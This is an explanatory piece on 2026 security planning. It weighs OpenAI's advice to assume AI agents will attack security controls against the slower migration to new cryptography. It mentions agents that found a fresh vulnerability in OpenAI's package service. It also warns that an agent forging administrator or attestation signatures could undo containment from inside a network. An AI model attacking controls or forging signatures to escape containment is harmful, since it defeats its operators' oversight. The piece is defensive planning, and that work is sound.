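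OpenAI's technical report advises organisations to assume that models will find new vulnerabilities and attack the security controls themselves, so a break-in at one point should give access to as little as possible. This fits what happened in July, when agents found a new vulnerability in OpenAI's package service after OpenAI had repaired it. But a small company can't afford to build several independent network barriers or spend an extra fifth of its computing budget on monitoring. The report still counts least privilege, separation between systems and strong authentication among the basics.

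The NSA and large technology companies want organisations to replace vulnerable cryptography now. They are preparing for attacks that would leave few traces, so a list of past break-ins can't show that such attacks are unlikely. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their migration, but recommended that most users improve their general security while taking "a measured approach" to it.

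For an AI developer testing models that can find zero-days, the 2026 incidents favour OpenAI's approach. No list of known weaknesses will be complete, so the developer should first limit what an agent can reach and have a working shutdown. The freight company would gain more from basic security, so it should cancel its exposed passwords, restrict its coding agent and repair its maintenance program before it rewrites any cryptography. It can get much of its new encryption from suppliers through ordinary updates.

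Both should identify now where they rely on old algorithms. They should first replace the ones that protect long-lived secrets and the ones used to sign administrator tokens, software updates and attestation records. An agent that could forge those signatures might undo the other containment measures from inside the network.
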